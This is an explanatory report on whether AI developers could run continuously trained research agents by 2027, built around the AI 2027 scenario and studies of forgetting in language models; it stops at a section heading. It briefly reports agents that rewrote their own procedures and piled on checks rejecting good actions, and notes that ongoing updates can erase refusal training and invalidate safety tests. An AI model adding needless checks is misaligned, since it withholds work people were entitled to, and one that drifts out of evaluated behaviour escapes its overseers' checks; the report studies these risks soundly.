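# Could frontier AI developers run research agents under continuous training by 2027?

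## What would it mean to keep training a research agent while it works?

Continuous training means repeatedly updating an AI model on data from its own work while the model stays in use. Most of today's chatbots and coding agents do not learn this way. Their developers train a model, test it, and then run it unchanged until a newer one replaces it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop, describes a fictional American company called OpenBrain that has a research agent in January 2027. A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and interprets AI experiments over hours or days with little human help. OpenBrain retrains its agent every day on what it produced the day before, and the training never ends. This report examines whether frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build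 the most capable models, could make and run such an agent by the end of 2027. The answer depends partly on how they make and use models now.

### How developers make and use a model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron influences the others. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has an estimated trillion weights, according to Transformer's news article *Teaching AI to learn*. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the network responds usefully to its inputs.

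Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word in roughly an internet's worth of text, such as "you" after "Pleased to meet". This stores a vast amount of knowledge in the weights, but the resulting model is a poor assistant. Post-training makes it useful to people. Developers show the model examples of instructions and good responses, then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make well-scored behaviour more likely. A typical task is to repair a broken computer program. The model makes many attempts, an automatic test scores each one, and the algorithm makes the steps that led to working repairs more likely. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, gains in ability come increasingly from post-training.

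In RL, the model already generates much of its own training material by attempting tasks, so OpenBrain's agent is a smaller step from ordinary practice than it first sounds. The difference would be that training has no end date and the model does real work in the meantime.

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls them "snapshots", and its test results come from the final snapshots unless it notes otherwise. The two products share the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic published the document on September 1, 2026 and gives the model's knowledge cutoff, when its training data ends, as June 2026. The model could get information about events in July or August only from outside sources, such as a web search.

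A model's weights stay frozen after release. Telling the model that it did a good job doesn't change them, as Transformer points out, and when Claude seems to remember a user, it is reading notes that the software around it keeps in a separate database. This external memory can change what an agent does next week, so many researchers treat it as a kind of learning too. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, the opening post of a series on agents built from large language models (LLMs), defines a continual learner as any agent that "undergoes persistent updates during deployment". The updates may be to the weights, the text the model has in front of it, its stored notes, its tools, or the software connecting them. Continuous training is therefore one way to achieve continual learning, which means gaining new knowledge and skills without losing old ones. Many researchers consider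 the lack of continual learning a major obstacle to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do practically any intellectual work a person can do.

### What happens in *AI 2027*

The scenario contains two claims about training that are easy to confuse. The weaker one concerns Agent-1, a model OpenBrain develops in late 2025 that is especially good at helping with AI research. By then, Kokotajlo and colleagues write, "finishes training" has become "a bit of a misnomer", because models are "frequently updated" with additional data or partly retrained to fix weaknesses. For example, if the model writes good Python but struggles with obscure programming languages, OpenBrain generates practice data in those languages. If it fits badly into the company's routines, OpenBrain trains it to use Slack, an office messaging program. In both cases, people notice the weakness and decide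 what to train on.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's February 2026 review of its own scenario, counts this claim as borne out because OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably different continuations of one pretrained model. That is a common guess among outsiders, but OpenAI had not confirmed it. One reader objected that "frequently" had suggested something closer to retraining every day or week, and gave the prediction a B or B minus. The AI Futures Project replied that the scenario has continual learning arriving in early 2027, so nobody should read it as a forecast for the end of 2025. The reply is fair to the text, but it also means that the good mark for Agent-1 lends little support to the 2027 forecast, since releasing several models from one pretrained base is much easier than training one model without a break.

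The stronger claim is that Agent-2 is "built to never really finish training". Every day it receives new weights, trained on data that the previous version generated the day before. In January 2027, OpenBrain is training it on synthetic data, which AI systems produce and OpenBrain filters for quality, and on recordings of people solving long tasks, which cost about $4 billion a year (roughly 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour). Agent-2 also undergoes almost continuous RL on a growing collection of video games, coding challenges and research tasks.

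In symbols, let Wₙ be the weights in use on day n, and Dₙ the data that the agent generates that day while running on them. Then

Wₙ₊₁ = Train(Wₙ, Dₙ).

The formula shows that each day's data depends on the weights, which depend on all the earlier data. A useful trick that the agent finds in the first week can improve the material it learns from in the second, and a bad habit can make that material worse. If daily updates start at the beginning of January, about sixty will have built on one another by March.

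By March 2027 the loop spans five huge datacenters. Three run copies of Agent-2 day and night to produce synthetic training data, and two update the weights. Using more sites to run the model than to train it is plausible for this kind of learning, because the agent has to carry out a long task in full, often many times, before there is anything to score.

A model can learn from its own output if it first uses extra computing power to produce better work than it normally would. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a method for this called iterated distillation and amplification, which OpenBrain perfects in their scenario for Agent-2's successor, Agent-3. Developers start with a model, M₀, and use far more computing power on each problem than usual. They let it think for longer, run many copies in parallel, check the results and keep only the best. This system, Amp(M₀), is slow and needs a lot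 of computation, but it produces better work than M₀ does on the first try. The developers then train a new model, M₁, to reach the same results quickly and with less computation, and repeat the procedure from M₁. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo became superhuman in roughly this way, with a search through possible moves as the computationally intensive step.

The method works only if good attempts can be told from bad ones. Otherwise, the next model learns to imitate noise. Early versions have worked for years on mathematics and coding problems that have a clear right answer. For Agent-3, AI 2027 assumes that models have also become good judges of less definite things, such as the quality of a piece of work. Research needs that ability far more than bug-fixing does, but AI 2027 gives no argument that models will have it.

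### Four arrangements

"Keeping a model in training" can refer to four quite different arrangements, and evidence about one may have little bearing on the others.

| Arrangement | When the working agent gets new weights | What the new training data consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Separate versions | Every few weeks or months | Whatever the developer assembles for the new version |
| Frequent checkpoints | Every few hours or days | Material from one ongoing training run, such as practice tasks or users' sessions |
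| Daily training on the agent's own research | About once a day | Experiments, code and results that the agent itself has just produced |
| Weight changes within a task | While the agent is still working on the task | Whatever the agent meets in that task |

The familiar approach is to release separate versions of a model, such as Claude Fable 5.1. The developer has time to test each version before release and can change the training recipe completely between versions. This approach still has some of the difficulties of continuous training. In their survey *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that each round of post-training can erode what earlier rounds established, and they treat successive revisions of a released model as a continual-learning problem in its own right.

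With frequent checkpoints, training continues in the background while the developer regularly deploys a fresh copy of the weights. This differs from releasing separate versions partly in how often the model is replaced. But a company that replaces its model every day cannot spend several weeks testing each replacement, so at some point the shorter interval means the developer has to work differently. The training data need not come from the agent's own work. For example, a developer could update a coding assistant every day on practice problems that it has never encountered in deployment.

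Daily training on the agent's own research closes that gap, and *AI 2027* describes this arrangement for Agent-2. *Perspectives on continual learning*, a later post in the series on LLM agents, reads the scenario in much the same way, as near-continuous RL with daily weight updates. *AI 2027* does not specify how much of the previous day's data comes from research that OpenBrain wanted done anyway, and how much from exercises set up for training. The distinction matters because real research often lacks the built-in scoring that exercises have. If Agent-2 trained only on exercises, it would be closer to the frequent-checkpoint arrangement with an unusually ambitious set of tasks. The scenario later describes Agent-3 as learning from records of research attempts labelled by whether they succeeded, which suggests that Kokotajlo and colleagues had real research in mind.

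The scenario does not require the weights to change within a task. A copy of Agent-2 that starts an experiment on Tuesday morning can work all day on Tuesday's frozen weights, while its records go into the training that produces Wednesday's. Changing weights in the middle of a task is a separate line of research, which Hou and colleagues discuss as test-time training. Google's Titans design, for example, attaches a small memory module to a larger model. The module adjusts its own weights when the input is surprising, while the larger model's weights stay fixed. Test-time training attracts attention because it looks more like how a person learns halfway through a job, but it is nearly irrelevant to Agent-2. OpenBrain could run its daily loop even if test-time training never worked, and perfecting Titans would not show that sixty or three hundred rounds of training on an agent's own research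 improve the agent.

### Could it be done, is it being done, would anyone choose it?

A company might be able to train a research agent continuously but choose not to, or it might already be doing so without telling anyone. Each possibility requires different evidence.

To test whether continuous training is feasible, researchers need to train a model repeatedly on new material, ideally its own output, and measure both the abilities it gains and those it loses, since training on new material can damage older abilities. The results may not carry over to larger models or different tasks. Severe forgetting in a small model does not prove that a large one would forget as badly, and daily improvement at short coding jobs, where feedback arrives within minutes, does not show that an agent could improve daily at experiments that run for days.

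It is harder to establish what developers are doing now, because outsiders depend on what they disclose and public releases are a poor guide. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes how frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily, and told reporters that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's researchers use Model 2 to write software and generate AI training data. Generating training data resembles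 one part of OpenBrain's loop, but a company can do this for years without feeding the data back into the same model every day.

The scenario illustrates why a lack of public evidence for continuous training is only weak evidence that no developer is doing it. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 from the public, partly because it is dangerous and partly because further training still improves it so much that there is no particular reason to stop and sell a product. Only about 200 employees, 50 government officials and some spies know everything it can do. An outsider looking only at released products in January 2027 would see separate versions rather than a model in continuous training.

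Whether a developer would want such an agent depends mostly on its drawbacks and the alternatives. The attraction is that it might improve as human researchers do, by learning over years from their own successes and failures. According to *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, nothing has yet made LLM agents as good at research from start to finish as capable people become this way. The drawback is that an agent that keeps changing is hard to test. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warned that if models go on learning after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains why. What a model learns about refusing harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, and further updates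 can overwrite it.

A forecaster can think developers are more likely to be able to build continual-learning agents than to choose to deploy them widely. For the series on LLM agents, a handful of AI safety researchers answered a question about how likely it was that such agents would be widespread within three years. One respondent put it at 40%, but would have said about 65% for working prototypes that cost, reliability or security kept out of wide use. These numbers are weak evidence because there were so few respondents, and the question covered all continual learning, including the kind that works through notes. Still, a research agent that never leaves the company is closer to a prototype than to a widespread product. Another respondent thought that developers hold back because they cannot know what users will write, and so cannot control what a model would learn from them. OpenBrain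 largely avoids that problem by keeping Agent-2 in-house, but it would still have to check every day whether the new weights were as safe as the previous day's.

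## Why does training on new material damage what a model already knows?

The same weights hold everything a model has learned, so training it to write better Python, for example, can make it worse at translating French. Researchers call a large loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. OpenBrain would therefore have to check each day's weights for lost abilities as well as for safety.

A training step begins by measuring the model's error on some examples. The gradient of that error is a list with one number per weight, showing how fast the error would rise if that weight increased. The training algorithm moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with new examples. If all the examples come from a new task, the gradient contains no information about old tasks, so the algorithm changes a weight that an old task depends on as readily as any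 other.

### An example with two weights

A model with only two weights is enough to show the problem. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and its output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Task A is to output 1 when the input is (1, 0). The output on that input is w₁, so A requires w₁ = 1. Task B is to output 0 when the input is (1, 1), which requires w₁ + w₂ = 0. Suppose the model has already learned A and its weights are (1, 0). On B's input, it outputs 1 instead of 0.

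The model is then trained on B alone, with the error ½(w₁ + w₂)². Both inputs are 1, so both weights have the same gradient and fall by the same amount at each step. With a step size of 0.1, the first update takes them from (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.1) and the second to (0.82, −0.18). They continue in a straight line to (0.5, −0.5), where B's output is correct but A's has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

This damage occurred because training split the correction equally between a weight that A relies on and one that A does not use. It was avoidable, since the weights (1, −1) fit both tasks. Moving the weights too far was not the cause, because (0.5, −0.5) is the solution to B nearest the starting point, at a distance of about 0.71, while (1, −1) is at a distance of 1.

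Training on A and B together solves the problem. The error is then ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₁ + w₂)². Whenever B's part lowers w₁ below 1, A's part raises it again, but A's part has no effect on w₂, which can keep falling. The weights settle at (1, −1), the only point where both errors are zero. Ordinary training works this way, with examples of everything shuffled together. The problem arises when material arrives in sequence, as Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989 under the name "catastrophic interference".

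Mixing in old examples requires the developer to store them and keep training on them, at a cost that grows with the number of tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a way to do without them, called elastic weight consolidation. While the network learns B, it minimises

L(w) = L_B(w) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − w*ᵢ)².

Here L_B is the error on B, w*ᵢ is the value of weight i after learning A, and λ sets how much A matters relative to B. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the network's behaviour on A depends on weight i. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to A.

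In the two-weight model, F₁ is 1, and F₂ is 0 because changing w₂ doesn't affect A's output. With λ = 1, the formula becomes ½(w₁ + w₂)² + ½(w₁ − 1)², which is exactly the error for training on both tasks. The model again ends at (1, −1), but without training on A's example. In a real network, the penalty only approximates the old task's error, and the approximation can get worse as the weights move away from where the developer measured F.

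Equal springs on both weights would not have worked. With λ = 1, they lead to (⅔, −⅓), so A's output is 0.67 instead of 1 and B's is 0.33 instead of 0. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that uniform penalties also failed in a network learning to recognise handwritten digits under a series of different pixel scramblings. The penalties protected the old task but left too little freedom to learn the new one. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in sequence, with a maximum total score of 10 for reaching human level on every game. Agents without a penalty never learned to play more than one game and stayed below 1 in total, while agents with penalties scaled to each weight's importance learned several.

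### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains for a very long time can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This is a separate failure from forgetting. It cannot happen in the two-weight model, which would correct a given error just as fast on its thousandth task as on its first.

Deeper networks can almost completely lose the ability to learn new tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a long series of equally hard tasks. Each task was to tell apart photographs from two of 1,000 categories, such as cats and houses. They tested the network only on the task it had just learned, so forgetting earlier tasks could not lower its score. On early tasks it classified up to 88% of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task it did about as well as, or worse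 than, a linear network, a far simpler model with no hidden layers.

A second experiment started with five categories and added five at a time, while the network kept training on all the old ones. At first this network did better than one trained from scratch on the same categories. After 40 categories it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

The result most relevant to a research agent comes from a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk using PPO, an RL algorithm that developers have also used on language models. The robot improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed every time. The task, including the floor's friction, stayed the same throughout, but in RL the agent's behaviour determines what data it gets, so the data changed as the robot learned. Most of the network's artificial neurons had gone dormant, meaning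 they were almost never active. A dormant neuron contributes almost nothing to the output, so training barely adjusts it and it tends to stay dormant.

Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline by resetting a tiny share of the least-used neurons to random weights at each step and slightly penalizing large weights. The failure is therefore not inherent in neural networks. They did not test language models, because a systematic study needs thousands of times as much computation as a single training run, and one run of a large model costs millions of dollars. It is unknown whether a model with a trillion weights would lose plasticity after a year of daily RL.

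### How much do language models forget?

Early experiments on language models found severe forgetting. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained models of 1 to 7 billion weights on five writing tasks in a row, from simplifying text to composing headlines, without reusing data from earlier tasks. LLaMA-7B's score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell from 37.3% to 24.1%, about what guessing would score with four answers per question. The score of Alpaca, a version of the same model already trained on a wide variety of instructions, fell less, from 39.3% to 29.9%.

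They also found that larger models forgot more, which would be bad news for frontier developers. But on the knowledge test, the smallest model in that comparison started at 27.2%, barely above guessing, so its score had little room to fall. The largest started at 33.1%, which left more room for a drop.

Ordinary post-training looks much less destructive. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 publicly available models, including the 32-billion-weight QwQ-32B, with the versions they came from. They counted the questions that each model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards, because a model that forgets one president and learns another keeps the same average score. They then subtracted the changes that guessing would produce, since two models that flipped a coin on yes-or-no questions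 would otherwise seem to "forget" a quarter of the answers.

After training on step-by-step reasoning, most models that started from a pretrained base improved greatly at mathematics and logic. They forgot little overall, though losses were moderate in general knowledge and large on questions about culture. Larger models tended to forget less. Harmon and colleagues conclude that continual-learning experiments differ from how people actually post-train models. But they compared models before and after a stage of training that developers had designed as a whole and judged good enough to release, so their results are little evidence of what would happen over sixty or three hundred unattended updates in a row.

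Some measured forgetting may also be reversible, because a model can retain knowledge but stop producing it in response to the test's wording. In research that Hou and colleagues summarise, part of the apparent loss in sequential training was of this kind. It would still be a nuisance in a working agent, but it should be easier to repair than a real loss of knowledge.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

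Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that RL causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate fixed example answers. This matters for Agent-2 because it learns largely through RL. They trained a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-weight robot model on picking up a can. For each method, they trained dozens of versions with different settings, then compared those that had learned the new task equally well. Scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with RL but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

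Their explanation is that RL finds solutions closer to the model's original behaviour. RL is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just produced. Suppose a model has to indicate that a pictured digit is even by answering with any even digit. When shown a 4, it initially answers "4" 60% of the time, "6" 20% of the time and odd digits otherwise. Rewarding correct answers can remove the odd digits and scale up the rest, to 75% "4" and 25% "6". Supervised examples that happen to label every even picture "6" would instead push the model to 100% "6". Both results are fully accurate, but the second is a much bigger change from the original.

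A standard measure of such changes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For original answer probabilities p and new probabilities q, it is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)],

summed over the possible answers y. In this example it is 0.22 for the rewarded model and 1.61 for the one trained on "6". Shenfeld and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting RL reaches the perfectly accurate solution with the smallest divergence. To predict forgetting, they swap p and q and take the average over inputs from the new task. This accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small digit-recognition network and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved did much worse, at 34% to 58% in the small network, which fits the two-weight example, where the nearest solution to B still damaged A.

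RL's advantage seems to come from the data rather than the algorithm. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning on answers from an RL-trained model forgot no more than models trained with RL, and those fine-tuned on labels chosen to minimise the divergence forgot less.

Later work has weakened the case that on-policy data is what matters. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) points out that comparisons between RL and supervised fine-tuning usually change several things at once. When it varied each factor separately in smaller models learning from larger ones, the learning rate (the size of each training step) determined how much they forgot. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a different reason for the advantage, based on a derivation for a very simple classifier. It argues that even correct examples carry incidental stylistic preferences, and that fitting those can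 disturb earlier answers. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting from both methods in the released models they tested.

RL can also cause a model to forget a lot when it learns tasks one after another. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 2 to 8 billion weights on a sequence of five recent image-and-text tasks, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. With the strongest standard RL method, the 4-billion-weight model averaged 70.1% when tested on each task right after training on it, but only 55.9% across all five at the end. With supervised fine-tuning, the average fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. RL did better, but losing 14 points over five tasks would be far too much for an agent that updates every day.

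Luo, Wang and colleagues argue that the divergence has to be measured on the old tasks, because behaviour on the new task can be a poor guide to changes elsewhere. The two-weight model supports this argument, since (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −1) both output 0 on task B's input. No measurement on that input can tell them apart, even though one ruins performance on task A and the other preserves it. Shenfeld and colleagues' rule may hold when the solutions that training finds are similar enough, but it is not guaranteed to hold.

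### When the model produces its own training data

In most of these experiments, forgetting follows a change of task. Daily training on an agent's own work adds another possible cause, because each update changes the work that the next update trains on. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can cause forgetting even when the set of practice problems never changes.

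The kind of RL the researchers study favours attempts that score above the model's average on the same problem, so the model learns nothing from problems where all its attempts succeed or all fail. As the model changes, so do the problems it learns from and the solutions it practises. To isolate the effect of these changes, the researchers saved the successful attempts from RL runs and trained fresh copies of the models on them, either in the original order or shuffled. Although the data were identical, the original order caused more forgetting in all six settings.

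During full RL, an 8-billion-weight model gained 28.2 percentage points on mathematics when each problem was scored by its best success rate so far. But it lost 17.5 of those points during training, so its actual score rose by only 10.7. Mixing in old successful attempts cut the loss to 4.5 points. On a set of number puzzles, a smaller model stopped improving within 150 steps. It had forgotten how to solve some problems so thoroughly that it no longer produced any correct attempts to learn from. An agent that trains only on its latest work could permanently lose a skill in the same way, unless its developer kept the older records.

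*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment most like Agent-2 in form, which is also one of the smallest. Models of 0.6 and 3 billion weights answered medical questions with explanations, then trained on their correct attempts. They went through anatomy, biochemistry and dentistry in turn. The smaller model's anatomy score declined as it trained on the later subjects. After all three, it scored 29.4% on anatomy, while a copy protected by a version of elastic weight consolidation scored 30.5%. The protection therefore helped by only 1.1 percentage points, but this comparison doesn't measure how much the unprotected model forgot.

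Yu and colleagues also tested agents that kept their weights fixed and rewrote their instructions, skill libraries or memories. Agents that revised their own working procedures to handle difficult customer-service tasks averaged 41.8% on simple ones. When the researchers told the revising model to preserve what had worked before, the average was 52.8%. Without that instruction, the procedures had accumulated extra checks that rejected good actions. This kind of damage can therefore occur even when the weights are frozen, though a developer can undo it by restoring an old file.

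### How close is this to frontier training?

None of these experiments combines a model of frontier size with a long series of updates.

| Experiment | Size of models | Training sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Dohare and colleagues | Small image and robot-control networks | Thousands of image tasks; tens of millions of robot steps |
| Luo, Yang and colleagues | 1 to 7 billion weights | Five writing tasks |
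| Harmon and colleagues | Up to at least 32 billion | Stages of ordinary post-training |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 3 and 7 billion | One new task |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | 2 to 8 billion | Five image-and-text tasks |
| Shen and colleagues | 1.7 to 8 billion | One RL run on a fixed set of problems |
| Yu and colleagues | 0.6 and 3 billion | Three medical subjects |

A model with 8 billion weights is less than a hundredth the size of Gemini 3 Pro, if the estimate of a trillion is right. Shenfeld and colleagues say that their rule's behaviour at frontier scale "remains unknown", and Shen and colleagues leave larger models to future work. Harmon and colleagues' results give some reason to expect larger models to forget less. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also found that larger models kept more of their helpfulness and safety training when researchers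 fine-tuned them on school mathematics.

Trials that update a model while it is in use are smaller still. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) used two GPUs to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 conversations in which another model tried to make it break its rules. With the best training method, the model's success rate at resisting rose from 27% to 75%, and it lost only about 4 percentage points on earlier conversations. But those conversations all tested the same skill, so the result does not show whether the model got worse at anything else.

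Most of the sequential experiments are also harsher than real training would be. They switch abruptly between unrelated tasks and withhold the old data, whereas OpenBrain could keep all of Agent-2's earlier training data and mix some into each day's update. Hou and colleagues report that when researchers did this while continuing to pretrain models with up to 10 billion weights, the loss of performance on the original material was close to negligible.

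Even a tiny loss could matter if it recurred every day. Suppose an agent lost 0.1% of its remaining ability at some unpractised task with each daily update. It would keep about 94% of that ability after 60 days, but only 69% after a year. A test of 1,000 questions could not reliably detect a single day's loss, so the developer would have to compare each new checkpoint with much older ones as well as with yesterday's.

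## How well do the methods against forgetting work on language models?

The most dependable remedy is replay, which means training on old material alongside the new. The algorithm then minimises

L = L_new + λL_old,

where L_new is the error on the new material, L_old is a penalty for changes on the old, and λ sets how much the old material counts. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, compared two penalties. One is the model's ordinary error at predicting the old text. The other is the KL divergence between its predictions on that text before and after training, which penalises any change in behaviour. Both greatly reduced forgetting in a 205-million-weight model that moved from general web text to mathematics, and the divergence worked slightly better.

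The developer does not need the old text, because a language model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model, with 2 million weights, on four kinds of digit problem in turn: addition, reversal, sorting and addition modulo 1,000. Without replay, the model lost each skill as it learned the next. It kept all four when a frozen copy of it generated examples of the earlier tasks to replay before each new one.

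They then taught Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, to a 1-billion-weight Llama model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. To get replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document, and it produced the start of a medical paper, a passage about Cinderella and some Python code. Penalising divergence on this text almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. Text from another model's training data worked equally well with the same penalty. But training the model to predict that text caused more forgetting than using no replay, perhaps because the text was also new to the model.

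Replay cannot help a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-weight model on 100 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), or about 17,000 tokens per weight. Afterwards, it could improve its Spanish only by losing English. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish and keep its English. They cite estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a trillion-weight model could store 250 to 500 gigabytes. Outsiders don't know how close frontier models are to that limit.

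Replay adds computation to each update, but it can reduce the number of updates needed. Small training steps reduce forgetting, though the model needs proportionally more of them. With replay, the 6-million-weight models could be trained with large steps and reach the same level of Spanish sooner, with little forgetting.

### Changing fewer weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the model uses

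W′ = W + BA

instead, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. A table with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights. If B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, they have about 524,000 between them, or 3% as many. Training is therefore cheaper, and the developer can undo it by removing BA.

Even with W frozen, the addition changes how the model responds to old tasks as well as new ones. In the experiment with the 205-million-weight model, LoRA learned less mathematics than full training and forgot more. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, found instead that LoRA forgets less. Marek and colleagues used the same small step size for every method, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage, since it usually needs larger steps. A developer could train a separate addition for each task, but would then need a way to choose between them.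 A single addition that changes every day can forget just as the full model can.

Sparse methods update only the weights that matter most for the new material. One of them, sparse memory fine-tuning, gives the model a large set of memory slots and changes only the few that the new text uses. RL may already be somewhat sparse, since Fallah and colleagues cite evidence that it mostly changes a small part of a language model.

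### Using the model as its own teacher

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, both are the same model, but the teacher gets extra help, such as a worked solution in its prompt. The student answers without that help, and training moves its probabilities for each token toward the teacher's. The student learns from its own answers, so the data are on-policy. The teacher's answers also tend to stay close to what the model would have produced without the help, which limits how far each update moves it.

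Self-distillation can go wrong when the teacher is given too much information. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi et al., 2026) surveys this work and describes experiments on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights that learned mathematics from teachers with detailed hints. A teacher that has seen the solution expresses little doubt, so the students stopped expressing doubt too. They improved quickly on familiar problems, but their performance on unfamiliar ones fell by up to 40%. The survey also reports that simply repeating self-distillation over a long training run can make training collapse, which is a serious problem for an agent that is supposed to repeat it every day.

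### Parts that learn at different speeds

In a standard language model, the part that handles the current text adapts with every token but retains nothing once the text is gone, while the layers that store most of the knowledge from pretraining stay frozen. *Nested Learning* (2025), a paper from Google, proposes a chain of blocks that update at different intervals between these two extremes, for example every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens. When the fastest block overwrites information, a slower one may still have it and can pass it back. Each update requires computation only for the blocks that are due, and a developer could start from an existing model's weights instead of pretraining a new one.

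*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) reports that Hope, Google's test model for this idea, predicted text better than a standard model and found details in long documents more reliably than several rivals. Neither ability depends on retaining knowledge through a long series of updates. Behrouz and colleagues later wrote that the design only postpones forgetting, because it still has to fit everything into a fixed number of weights. Knowledge can also be lost when several blocks update at once, as all three would every 10,000 tokens in the example.

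*Nested Learning* points out that what a model learns through test-time training during a task disappears along with the text it came from. For a later agent to use it, it would have to be transferred to weights that persist.

### Google's sleep framework

Moving recent learning into lasting weights is the purpose of the sleep framework. Google announced it on October 27, 2026 in Google Research's *The sleep framework*, although a version of the underlying paper had been public since September 2025. The model alternates between waking periods, when it takes in new material, and sleep, when it works mainly on what it already has. Sleep has four steps:

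1. **Compute.** The algorithm calculates new weights for a fast block but does not apply them yet.
2. **Consolidate.** The model as it stands becomes the teacher. The student has the new weights, plus a small set of untrained weights in the next, slower block. Training adjusts only this added set until the student's output matches the teacher's.
3. **Update.** The new weights go into the fast block, and the algorithm clears any sets added to that block during earlier sleeps, so that it can reuse the space.
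4. **Dream.** The model writes practice material about what it has recently learned, sometimes drawing on unrelated parts of its knowledge. The algorithm keeps the examples that would change the weights most and a few random ones, then trains a separate copy of the model on each. It rewards the model for writing material that made a copy better at the task.

The order of the first three steps matters because the teacher still has the knowledge that the fast block is about to lose. The drawback is that the model keeps growing. Behrouz and colleagues suggest reserving the extra weights in advance and switching them on as needed, but a model with a sleep phase every night for a year would need a large reserve.

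Their experiments used models of 1 to 8 billion weights. In the clearest test of retention, a model learned to translate two languages it had never seen, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that had the lessons only in its prompt lost most of its gains in this sequence. With three levels of consolidation, the model scored nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than the prompt on at least one of the languages. IT之家's *告别知识截止日* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, describes the result as close to zero loss over multiple stages of learning, but the test covered only two languages.

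A second experiment measured how well a model could answer questions about passages it had studied but could no longer see. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL, an earlier method in which the model writes its own training material | 46.7 | 43.2 |
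| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Full sleep framework | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on practice material that the model wrote itself, which SEAL already did. The 200 passages were also learned in a single training run, so the test measures how well the model absorbs facts and provides little evidence about whether it keeps them through later updates.

The other gains were modest. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, an 8-billion-weight model scored 79.2% with consolidation, compared with 76.4% after ordinary RL and 73.8% before training. On eight visual puzzles with five attempts at each, a 1-billion-weight model succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 72.5% for SEAL, a difference of three attempts. Each training step took four times as much compute as a step of ordinary fine-tuning, although fine-tuning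 took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same mathematics scores.

### Eight methods on the same sequences

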